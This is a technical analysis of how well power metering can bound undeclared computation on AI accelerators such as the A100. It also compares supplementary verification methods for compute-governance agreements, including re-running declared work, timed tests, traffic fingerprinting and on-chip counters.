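With a shared error of 10% and an individual error of 8%, the total error is 12.8% for one chip and almost exactly 10% for 10,000 chips. Small manufacturing differences and independent sensor errors count as individual error. Shared error includes anything that affects all the chips in the same way, such as a wrong energy per operation, a different clock setting or a miscalibrated meter on the building's supply.

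Cooling is one example of a shared error, which metering more cards would not reduce. If a verifier calibrated a model on air-cooled V100s and then metered a hall of water-cooled ones that used 12% less energy for the same work, they would undercount the operations by at least 12%. The undercount would be about 16% if the air-cooled cards drew 300 W, including 80 W of overhead.

The calibration sample also creates a shared error. Suppose the energy per operation varies by 4% from chip to chip, and the verifier calibrates on 50 randomly chosen chips. The sample average is then uncertain by 4% / √50, or about 0.6%. The verifier applies that average to every chip, so the error depends on the size of the sample, not the fleet.

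For errors like those in the V100 experiment, the number of different jobs matters more than the number of chips. If 100 jobs of equal size each have an independent error of 15%, the error in their total is about 1.5%, provided the estimates are not too high or too low on average. But if one training run uses all the chips, they all do the same kind of work and the error stays at 15%. The second case matters more for compute thresholds, because they apply to the training of a single model.

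Calibration on a single chip can also miss some of the energy use of large runs, because chips in a cluster use energy to exchange results and draw power while they wait for each other. The training benchmark used only one GPU at a time, and the model by Tran and colleagues does not include communication between GPUs. A verifier would need to calibrate on a cluster large enough to have communication and waiting similar to the large run.

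Uneven loads cause less trouble. If one chip is idle at 80 W and another draws 380 W, subtracting 80 W of overhead for each chip from the combined 460 W leaves 300 W. At 1.5 pJ per operation, that gives 200 trillion operations a second, the same total as calculating each chip separately. A single meter can therefore cover many chips as long as all their operations use the same amount of energy. If some chips are training while others generate text, the verifier has to know how much of the energy went to each workload.

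## How much undeclared computation an energy reading leaves open

An energy reading only loosely limits how much computation an untrusted operator could have left undeclared. For a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues put the limit at 1.16 times the computation the chip could do at its fp16 peak in the same period. This is the worst case for a verifier who knows exactly how much energy the chip used, what declared work it ran and in which number format.

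### Why average error is the wrong measure

The errors reported for calibrated models are averages over jobs that researchers chose. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, reduced their average error in power to about 1%, but that figure is for ordinary training runs and doesn't limit how large the error could be for a job unlike any in the benchmark.

Suppose a model estimates the number of operations to within 10% for 99 jobs out of 100, but detects only a quarter of the operations in the other job. Its average error is at most 11%, which would be good enough for billing or planning. But an operator chooses which jobs to run, and could run that one every week. The verifier would then miss three quarters of the operations every time, and averaging over more weeks or chips would not help.

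Baker and colleagues consider estimating a chip's operations per joule by assuming that the user wants as many useful operations per second as possible. That assumption is reasonable for an honest operator, but an operator with something to hide may have other priorities.

Some proposals would slow AI development by restricting what goes into AI research. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that one way around almost any such restriction is to do the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. The amount of compute that could escape monitoring therefore matters more than the average accuracy of the count.

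Kimpson and colleagues calculate that amount. From the range of operation counts consistent with the reading, they define the ambiguity as:

β = (highest count − lowest count) / peak capacity

Peak capacity is the number of operations the chip could do in the same period at its published peak rate for the declared format. If β is 0.1, the reading leaves open undeclared computation of up to a tenth of peak capacity.

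### What the verifier has to assume

One of the calculation's two assumptions is that the meter's readings differ from the true power only by random noise that averages to zero. A verifier who measures for long enough therefore knows the energy exactly. The only remaining uncertainty is how the chip used that energy, and measuring for longer does not reduce it.

The other assumption is that the declared work ran in its declared format. The declared count is then the lowest possible count, and β becomes the largest possible amount of undeclared work divided by peak capacity. A power meter cannot confirm this assumption, so the verifier needs a separate check. If the declared work never ran, its time and energy were available for something else, and the limits below no longer hold.

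If the verifier could not check the format, the declared work might have used anywhere from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation, so the energy reading would rule out almost no undeclared computation.

### The energy limit

The energy the chip used in the period has three parts:

E = r·D + q·U + E₀

- E is the total energy, which the verifier reads from the meter.
- D is the number of declared operations, and r is their average energy.
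- U is the number of undeclared operations, and q is their average energy.
- E₀ is the overhead energy.

The verifier knows E and D. For r, q and E₀ it knows only the range each could lie in.

Undeclared work can only add energy, so a reading is suspicious only if it is too high. The most energy the declared work could honestly account for is r_max·D + E₀,max, where both unknowns are at the top of their ranges. A reading below this raises no alarm. Putting the three-part sum for E into that condition and solving for U gives:

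U ≤ [(r_max − r)·D + (E₀,max − E₀)] / q

The right-hand side is largest when r, E₀ and q are all at the bottom of their ranges. The limit that holds whatever their true values is therefore:

U ≤ [(r_max − r_min)·D + ΔE₀] / q_min

Here ΔE₀ is the width of the overhead range. The numerator is the energy the verifier cannot attribute to any particular use. Dividing it by q_min, the least energy an undeclared operation could use, gives the largest number of undeclared operations that energy could have powered.

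Dividing both sides by peak capacity gives a simple formula:

β_en(h) = s·h + b, where s = (r_max − r_min) / q_min and b = ΔP₀ / (q_min·F)

- β_en is the ambiguity if energy were the only constraint.
- h is the declared utilization, or D divided by peak capacity.
- s measures how uncertain the energy of the declared work is, compared with the lowest energy of other work.
- b is the contribution of the overhead. ΔP₀ is the width of the overhead range in watts, and F is the chip's published peak rate in the declared format.

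The length of the period cancels out, so the formula gives the same fraction for an hour as for a year. The energy per operation can also change from second to second, because only its average over all the operations affects the total.

q_min has to be a marginal energy because it is the least energy that one more operation could add. Averages are good enough for r_max and r_min because both include roughly the same overhead, which the subtraction removes.

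### The capacity limit

Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. Declared work at utilization h takes up at least a share h of the period, even at peak speed, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. The number of operations that fit into that time depends on the number format. If γ is the peak rate in the format of the undeclared work divided by the peak rate in the declared format, then:

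U / peak capacity ≤ (1 − h)·γ

Both limits apply at once, so the bound on β is whichever is lower:

β(h) = the smaller of s·h + b and (1 − h)·γ

The energy limit rises with utilization. More declared work means more energy whose use the verifier cannot pin down. The capacity limit falls with utilization, because more declared work leaves less free time. On a nearly idle chip there is plenty of time but little unexplained energy, and on a fully used chip there is plenty of unexplained energy but no time, so the bound at h = 1 is zero. The bound is highest in between, where the two limits are equal:

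h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

β* = γ·(s + b) / (s + γ)

These formulas hold as long as b is smaller than γ. If the overhead range alone made b larger than γ, the capacity limit would apply everywhere and the worst case would be γ, on an idle chip.

The formula for β* also shows how much the result depends on the verifier's knowledge of the declared work's energy. With exact knowledge, s would be zero and β* would fall to b. With no knowledge, s would be very large and β* would approach γ, the limit from capacity alone.

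A verifier checking one declaration knows h and can use β(h). But the operator decides how heavily to use its chips, so anyone designing an agreement in advance can rely only on β*.

### The result for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues calculate the bound for an A100 whose declared work is in fp16, using ranges they measured themselves:

- The declared work uses between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, the lowest and highest averages they found for large fp16 matrix multiplications.
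- Other work uses at least 0.51 pJ per operation, the lower end of the 95% confidence range for the marginal energy of int8 products of zeros.
- The overhead is uncertain by 41.2 W.
- The published peak is 312 trillion operations a second in fp16 and 624 trillion in int8, so γ is 2.

Dividing the 1.09 pJ range for declared work by 0.51 pJ gives s ≈ 2.14. The overhead range of 41.2 W is enough for 81 trillion operations a second at 0.51 pJ each, and dividing that by 312 trillion gives b ≈ 0.26. The worst case is then β* = 1.16, at a declared utilization of 42%.

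| Declared utilization | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound on β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 33% | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.96 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At 42% utilization, the chip does 131 trillion declared operations a second. These take 144 to 288 W, depending on the energy per operation, so up to 143 W could be going to undeclared work. Uncertainty about overhead adds up to 41 W, for a worst-case total of 184 W. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that is enough for 361 trillion undeclared operations a second, or 1.16 times the fp16 peak.

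The bound on β can exceed 1 because β compares undeclared operations in one format with the chip's capacity over the whole period in another. With 42% of the period taken up, the A100 could spend the remaining 58% on int8 operations at twice the fp16 rate, which gives a bound of 1.16. Int8 operations are less useful than fp16 operations for training a large model, but California's threshold counts integer and floating-point operations alike.

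Over a week, an A100's peak capacity is 1.9×10^20 fp16 operations. If the operator declares 42% of that, or 7.9×10^19, the verifier can only bound the undeclared work at 2.2×10^20 operations. The true total could be nearly four times the declared total and still be consistent with the energy reading.

The bound is high at normal utilizations. Real training usually achieves between 20% and 50% of peak, where the table gives 0.69 to 1.16. The meter is therefore least informative when an operator declares an ordinary utilization.

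For comparison, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that an audit based on companies' own job records could keep its error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. Nobody has yet tested the proposed system, and the 6% applies to how GPU-hours divide between types of work, not to how many operations ran. Still, the figure gives an idea of the accuracy that people designing such agreements hope for, and a power meter alone is far less accurate.

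### Between 0.41 and 1.16

The bound may overstate the problem. It combines the least favorable values for the energy of the declared work, the energy of the other work and the overhead, treating the three as independent. On a real chip they are connected, because everything runs at the same temperature and on the same power supply. For example, the lowest overhead reading came from a chip that no program had yet connected to, while a chip running declared work is already warm. Kimpson and colleagues do not show that all three extremes can occur together. If they can't, the true ambiguity is below 1.16.

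A test on hardware showed that the true ambiguity is at least 0.41.

A verifier who has to guarantee that no more than a certain amount went undeclared should use 1.16, because the analysis does not rule out any amount below that. The 0.41 is the better figure for judging power metering as a method, because no better analysis of the same information (total energy plus a checked format) could bring the worst case below 0.41 of a chip's capacity. On one A100, that is 7.7×10^19 operations a week.

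Some of the gap arises because the lower and upper limits are taken at different utilizations. The lower limit of 0.41 applies at a declared utilization of about 22%, where the formula gives 0.72, so the true value there lies between two numbers that differ by a factor of 1.8. Nobody has measured a lower limit near 42%, where the formula peaks, so the true worst case could be close to either end of the overall range.

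The choice of peak rates also explains some of the difference. The bound uses NVIDIA's published peaks, which Kimpson and colleagues could not reach with their software. At the rates they reached, 247 trillion fp16 or 308 trillion int8 operations a second, γ is only 1.25, so far fewer undeclared operations fit in a free second, and β* falls to 0.91.

The undeclared work at the worst point falls from 361 to about 225 trillion operations a second, a reduction of 38%. The fall looks smaller than this because 0.91 is a fraction of the lower fp16 rate.

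A verifier can rely on the lower figure only if the operator's software is no faster than the software used to measure the rates. Those rates come from one research team's tests of one matrix size, and an operator with skilled engineers might get closer to the published peak. Published peaks are the safer basis for a guarantee because no software can exceed them in the same format.

### What could widen or narrow the bound

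All of the A100 figures come from one team, using one chip model, one driver version and one computing cluster. As of early December 2026, nobody else appears to have published a replication or a reply. Kimpson's later work on supply current cites the bound but does not measure β again. The formula should apply to any accelerator, but its input ranges would have to be measured again.

Most of the known gaps would make the bound wider.

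The measured ranges leave out the effect of voltage because the researchers could not control the clock. At a lower clock and voltage, the bottom of the declared range and the floor for other work could both be lower than measured.

The range of 1.10–2.19 pJ per operation covers only large matrix multiplications, and real language-model layers can use more. If the declared work might be text generation for single users, which uses over 100 pJ per operation, the verifier would have to allow for so much energy that the capacity limit would be almost the only constraint left on undeclared computation.

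The floor of 0.51 pJ and the γ of 2 assume that int8 is the fastest arithmetic available and uses the least energy. The A100's 1-bit arithmetic could use even less, and the published fp4 peak on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips is four times the fp16 peak.

Kimpson and colleagues used the chip's own energy counter. They allowed for a 5% error in the overhead but treated the rest of the reading as exact. With a separate meter on the power feed, calibration error, conversion losses and cooling would all add to the energy that the verifier cannot attribute.

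The table changes one value in the formula at a time to show roughly how much each of these could matter. The last row uses a figure from the server with eight H100s, where a processor stress test added 460 W, or 57.5 W per GPU.

| Change | β* |
|---|---|
| None | 1.16 |
| Meter reads 17.5 W too low, 5% of a 350 W load | 1.21 |
| Declared work could use up to 3.21 pJ, the highest figure for language-model blocks | 1.43 |
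| Lower voltage cuts the bottom of the declared range and the floor by a factor of 1.5 | 1.49 |
| Other work could run at four times the declared peak rate | 1.56 |
| Processors add 57.5 W of uncertainty per chip | 1.33 |

These are illustrations, not measurements. For example, the voltage row doesn't account for the fact that a lower voltage would also mean a slower clock, leaving less capacity for undeclared work. None of the changes is large, because the capacity limit keeps β* below γ however uncertain the energy is.

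The bound might be narrower, because useful undeclared work would probably use more energy per operation than multiplying zeros. The same unexplained energy would then account for fewer operations.

The analysis also uses only total energy and ignores how power changes over time. Timing would add no information if the energy per operation and the overhead could vary freely from moment to moment. But real chips can change their power only so fast, their clocks follow fixed rules, and the operator may have declared a schedule. Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier who modeled these constraints could probably rule out more undeclared computation. The same team's simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* used the timing of power changes, but only to detect training.

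### From one chip to many

Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the formula to a whole data center, because the ambiguity depends on how the operator chooses to spread the declared work across chips and formats.

If all the chips behind one meter are identical and all the declared work is in one format, the unexplained energy adds up across chips, and so does the free time. The bound for the group, as a fraction of the group's capacity, is then the same as for one chip at the average utilization, whether every chip is 42% busy or some are full and others idle. With several formats or chip models, the group can't be treated as one chip, because an hour of free time allows a different number of operations on each chip.

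Other equipment behind the meter would widen the overhead range in either case. The uncertainty in energy per operation, which dominates β, would not average out over a large site if the operator ran the same kind of work everywhere.

If the single-chip bound carried over to a whole site, one with about 46,000 A100s, each at 42% declared utilization, could do up to 10^25 undeclared operations in a week without the energy reading being too high. The EU's threshold for an entire training run is also 10^25 operations. At the demonstrated ambiguity of 0.41, doing that many undeclared operations in a week would take about 129,000 chips.

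## What extra information narrows the range

A verifier who knows more than the energy total and the number format can rule out much more undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the worst-case ambiguity of an A100 would fall from 1.16 to 0.059 if the verifier could re-run the declared work and made certain assumptions about the undeclared work and the overhead. Most of that reduction also requires knowing the chip's clock frequency, which a verifier cannot yet establish when the operator might cheat.

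Each piece of information changes at least one of these inputs to the bound: the range of energy per operation for the declared work (the declared range), the least energy an undeclared operation could use (the floor), the overhead range, and the speed ratio γ. Each row of the table adds to the information in the rows above it.

| What the verifier adds | Input that changes | β* | What is measured and what is assumed | Available today? |
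|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format checked | Declared range becomes 1.10–2.19 pJ | 1.16 | Range measured; check assumed | Partly, by re-running samples |
| Declared work re-run at a known clock | Declared range shrinks to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | The 0.05 pJ is assumed | No, because the clock is unknown |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much as two measured transformer blocks | Floor rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | Blocks measured; resemblance assumed | An assumption about the operator |
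| Card warm throughout | Overhead range shrinks from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | Range measured; warmth assumed | An assumption about the card |
| Overhead reported reliably | Overhead range shrinks to 8.5 W | 0.030 | Assumed | No |

### The number format

The figure of 1.16 already assumes a separate check of the declared number format. One way to check the format is to re-run some of the work and compare the results. Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites DiFR, a method that re-runs text from a language model to check which number format produced it. This works because changing the format slightly changes the numerical results.

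Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation took place as claimed while keeping the model's parameters secret. These proofs are still slow to generate. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At peak speed, the same chip could run that pass in about 0.2 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a "hollow" model, whose parameters make the computation trivial, can pass some of these proofs using little compute.

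### The clock

The chip's clock speed indicates its voltage. The measured range of 1.10–2.19 pJ includes almost no effect from voltage, so knowing the clock speed would make the figure of 1.16 more reliable but would not lower it.

Kimpson and colleagues name three ways a verifier might learn the clock frequency:

- The chip could report it in a form that the verifier can authenticate.
- The facility could lock its chips to one frequency as a matter of policy.
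- An antenna could pick it up from the chip's radio emissions.

None of these is ready to deploy. The first needs secure reporting that current chips lack, and the second needs a way to confirm that the lock is in place. The third has so far given unreliable readings even at close range.

### Re-running the declared work

The verifier can re-run the declared program on the same data, using its own chips, and measure the energy used. This replaces a range that had to cover every kind of data with one measured figure, so the operator can no longer claim that its data took an unusually large amount of energy to process.

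Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's chips differ from the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume they differ by 0.05 pJ per operation, which gives a β* of 0.34. A difference of 0.02–0.04 pJ, similar to what they found among A100s of the same model, would give 0.29–0.32. They also try 0.2 pJ, to represent chips from different makers, and get 0.54. They did not measure the difference between chip generations, firmware versions or cooling systems.

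Differences between power meters could widen the gap. If the verifier's meter and the operator's disagree by 5%, the measured energy for work that uses 2 pJ per operation appears to differ by another 0.1 pJ per operation. Adding this to the assumed 0.05 pJ would raise β* to about 0.48.

At the worst point, re-running cuts the power the verifier cannot explain from 184 W to about 54 W, of which 41 W comes from uncertainty about overhead. Even a perfect re-run would leave a β* of 0.26.

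All of these figures hold only if the clock is known. Suppose the declared work uses 1.46 pJ per operation at the lowest voltage and 1.5 times as much, 2.19 pJ, at the highest. Re-running the work at one clock setting does not show which setting the operator used, so the verifier has to allow for the whole 0.73 pJ difference, and β* is about 0.98. Kimpson and colleagues likewise conclude that β* stays near 1 when the clock is unknown, so re-running adds very little to a check of the number format.

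The verifier can repeat a random sample of the declared jobs instead of all of them. If a fraction p of the declared jobs are false, the chance of catching at least one in n random checks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the jobs are false, however many jobs there are.

That 0.1% is a share of jobs, though, and one false entry for a very large job could hide more operations than thousands of false entries for small jobs. The verifier could choose jobs in proportion to their declared size, but a job that hides extra work is larger than declared, so it would be chosen too rarely for its true size. Sampling also misses any job the operator didn't record.

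### The kind of undeclared work

The floor of 0.51 pJ per operation comes from multiplying matrices of zeros, which nobody would have a reason to hide. Kimpson and colleagues therefore repeated the test with int8 blocks from Pythia-6.9B. They tested two versions of the block, which used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per added operation. The versions differ in how much of their work is attention, the step that relates each token to the others, which stayed in fp16. They took 2.53 pJ as the new floor, the lower end of the confidence range for the version that used less energy per operation. At this floor, the same unexplained energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations, which lowers β* from 0.34 to 0.071.

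This step would help even without re-running. With only the format check and the higher floor, the formula gives a β* of about 0.40. But lower voltage could reduce the floor, so an unknown clock weakens this result too.

The measurement is sound, but it may not apply to the work an operator would want to hide. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful computation uses as much energy per operation as these two blocks, and more efficient software could probably use less. In their other tests, large int8 products of zeros averaged 0.786 pJ per operation, and demanding operand values raised the energy by a factor of about 1.9. Subtracting overhead gives an estimate of roughly 1.2 pJ for each added int8 operation on realistic numbers. If undeclared work could run at close to this energy per operation, β* would be about 0.15 instead of 0.071.

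If we instead assume that the undeclared work runs in fp16, the floor is 0.76 pJ, from fp16 products of zeros. The speed ratio falls from 2 to 1, because undeclared operations are no faster than declared ones. β* becomes 0.66 with only the format check, and 0.23 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work at a known clock. These figures cannot be combined with the 0.071, because both assumptions change the floor and nobody measured the blocks entirely in fp16.

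Kimpson and colleagues justify the fp16 assumption by arguing that an operator secretly training a frontier model would very likely use fp16 or bf16, since int8 doesn't work for that kind of training. This argument is reasonable for an A100 but weaker for newer chips that can train in fp8. It also doesn't cover an operator running a finished model, since finished models can run well in int8.

### The state of the card

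The lowest overhead reading, 62.9 W, came from a card that no program had connected to. A card doing declared work has a program running and data in its memory, so Kimpson and colleagues dropped the readings that don't match that state. Of the 25 readings, 15 remained, and the lowest was 73.4 W. The highest was still 96.2 W, taken just after heavy computation, which remained because declared work is also heavy computation. With the 5% allowance for meter error, the overhead range is 31.3 W.

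How much this helps depends on what else the verifier knows. On its own, it lowers β* only from 1.16 to 1.12, because the declared range causes most of the uncertainty. After re-running, it lowers β* from 0.34 to 0.28. Adding the higher floor lowers β* to 0.059, and overhead accounts for about 70% of what is left.

If the verifier could read the overhead directly through a trusted channel at the site, the only remaining error would be the meter's own, which Kimpson and colleagues put at 8.5 W. That would give a β* of 0.030. The overhead may be difficult to read while a chip is computing, because a power meter measures only the total.

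### What the figures mean for 10,000 chips

A site with 10,000 A100s running at peak for 90 days could do about 2.4×10^25 fp16 operations. The table multiplies this by several values of β.

| β | Undeclared operations in 90 days | Compared with the EU threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16, with the format checked | 2.8×10^25 | 2.8 times |
| 0.41, the largest amount hidden in a test | 1.0×10^25 | Equal |
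| 0.34, after re-running at a known clock | 8×10^24 | 0.8 times |
| 0.059, with a higher floor and a warm card | 1.4×10^24 | 0.14 times |

These totals give only a sense of scale because they multiply a one-chip result, and Kimpson and colleagues do not show that it holds for a group of chips.

The same percentage allows more operations at a larger site. With 100,000 A100s, a β of 0.059 would allow 1.4×10^25 undeclared operations in 90 days, which is above the EU threshold.

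### Sensors as one of several layers

Baker and colleagues would use sensors as one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They argue that a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's weak points. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, but they are more likely to reveal that undeclared work exists than how many operations it took.

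In this scheme, the sensor layer also includes re-running the declared work on trusted chips to check that it is reproducible, while sensors would check that its computation adds up to the expected total. The A100 results suggest that this layer is weak unless the verifier knows the monitored chip's clock speed. If that chip reports its own clock speed, the sensor layer depends on the same hardware as the chip's security features, and a single attack could defeat both. Measuring the clock speed with an antenna would keep them separate, if someone could make that method reliable.

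Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four include both measurements made outside the chip and functions on the chip, and three of those four also include re-running declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that such methods, used with inspectors and cameras, would be enough for the sites under control, partly because the parties could switch off any hardware they could not verify. A power meter is well suited to confirming that hardware is off, because a chip without power does no operations, regardless of the overhead or the energy per operation.

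### Telemetry and timed tests

Another approach is to start with telemetry, since chips already report their power, clock speed and temperature, and add other evidence later. Public computing clusters that train open models could publish these readings with details of each job, so that researchers could test their methods on known work. For counting operations, the data could fill two gaps in the A100 study by showing how the energy per operation changes with clock speed and how it differs on other chips.

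Voluntarily published data would help with calibration, but it wouldn't provide evidence about an operator who wants to hide something. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that even the H100 has no tamper-proof log of its activity. Someone who controls the host computer can reset or forge the chip's counters, or stop them from reporting.

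Monfared and colleagues study timed tests as an alternative. The verifier generates two matrices from a fresh random number, so that the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. The chip multiplies them and returns a short digest of the result. The verifier checks the digest and how long it took, and repeats the test at intervals. A chip that is busy with something else should return the digest late.

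Tests that fill a chip's free time would lower the limit that free time sets on undeclared work. An A100 at 42% declared utilization has enough free time for undeclared int8 work equal to at most 1.16 times its fp16 capacity. If tests reliably filled half of that free time, the limit would fall to 0.58 times its fp16 capacity. The tests would also use electricity and computing time that the operator could have spent on other work.

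Monfared and colleagues describe the results as rough indicators of use rather than proofs. They expect matrix tests to be hard to offload to ordinary processors, smaller GPUs or a remote cloud. But Kimpson and colleagues note that the tests run on hardware the operator controls. An operator might be able to run them on a second accelerator hidden nearby.

### Recorded network traffic

A verifier could also learn what the declared work was from the data that enters and leaves the site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, describe a device for recording this traffic. Combined with the re-running that Cankaya sets out in the MIRI paper, it would work as follows:

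1. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if any of the data changes, and sends only the hash to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the original data.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator supplies the matching data to a sealed computing cluster at the site.
4. The cluster re-runs the work and checks that it produces the recorded output.

An exact re-run requires the chip model, the parameters in their number format, the way the work was split between chips, the software versions and the batch size. Power and timing measurements leave the number format and batch size uncertain. Once the verifier has confirmed these details, they can calculate the number of declared operations. Cankaya adds that re-running can show how heavily the work used the chip's matrix circuits.

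Re-running the declared work could also show how long it took, which the bound on β ignores. For declared work at 33% of peak, the bound assumes that the chip ran at full speed for a third of the time and was free for the rest. Real work is usually slower. If a re-run showed that the job needed the chip for at least 90% of the time, the free time would allow a β of at most 0.2, compared with 0.96 from the original bound. This works only if the operator could neither have run the job faster than the verifier did nor have fitted other work into moments when the matrix circuits were waiting for data. Kimpson and colleagues agree that measuring time as well as energy would restrict a cheating operator more, but leave the combined calculation to future work.

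Traffic records do not directly reveal undeclared work that sends nothing out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues aim instead to stop the operator from getting the results out. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit hidden channels to less than a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, sending out a model with 7 billion fp16 parameters would take about three and a half years, but the same channel could carry about 125 characters of text a second.

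The method is also easier to apply to inference than to training. For inference, the monitored unit can be as small as a few hundred accelerators, because little data crosses its boundary. Monitoring training requires either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links between chips. This is a drawback for compute thresholds, which mainly concern training.

Cankaya's design uses analog sensors only to detect radio signals or sound that could carry data past the taps. The MIRI paper argues that totals such as the number of training operations are not enough for the agreements it discusses, because they do not show which models ran or what people used them for. This objection doesn't apply to a rule that limits the total itself.

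### Counters built into the chip

The most direct solution would be a chip that counts its own operations and can prove the count is genuine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines such functions, including verifiable reports of how much compute a training run used. The components it considers include secure meters and monotonic counters, which can only count upwards, so an operator cannot reset them to hide past work.

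If a chip could reliably count its own operations, a verifier would not have to estimate them from energy use, which would avoid the uncertainty about operands, voltage and overhead. A simpler function could report only the clock and the overhead, the two readings that an external power meter doesn't provide. But a verifier who trusts the chip to report its clock could probably trust it to count its operations too. The power meter would then be useful mainly for catching a counter that reported far too few operations.

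O'Gara and colleagues list several obstacles. The chip has to resist physical tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including states, without exposing the operator's secrets, and the functions have to work across different chip designs. The functions also take a long time to reach mass production, so O'Gara and colleagues want the research to start before governments decide whether to use them.

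Cankaya doubts that rival states could trust such a chip. A manufacturer can hide a flaw by changing how it treats the silicon, without adding any circuits, and such a change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. O'Gara and colleagues treat tampering as a problem for further research, but Cankaya recommends giving up on processors that both sides trust and having each side check the results on its own hardware.
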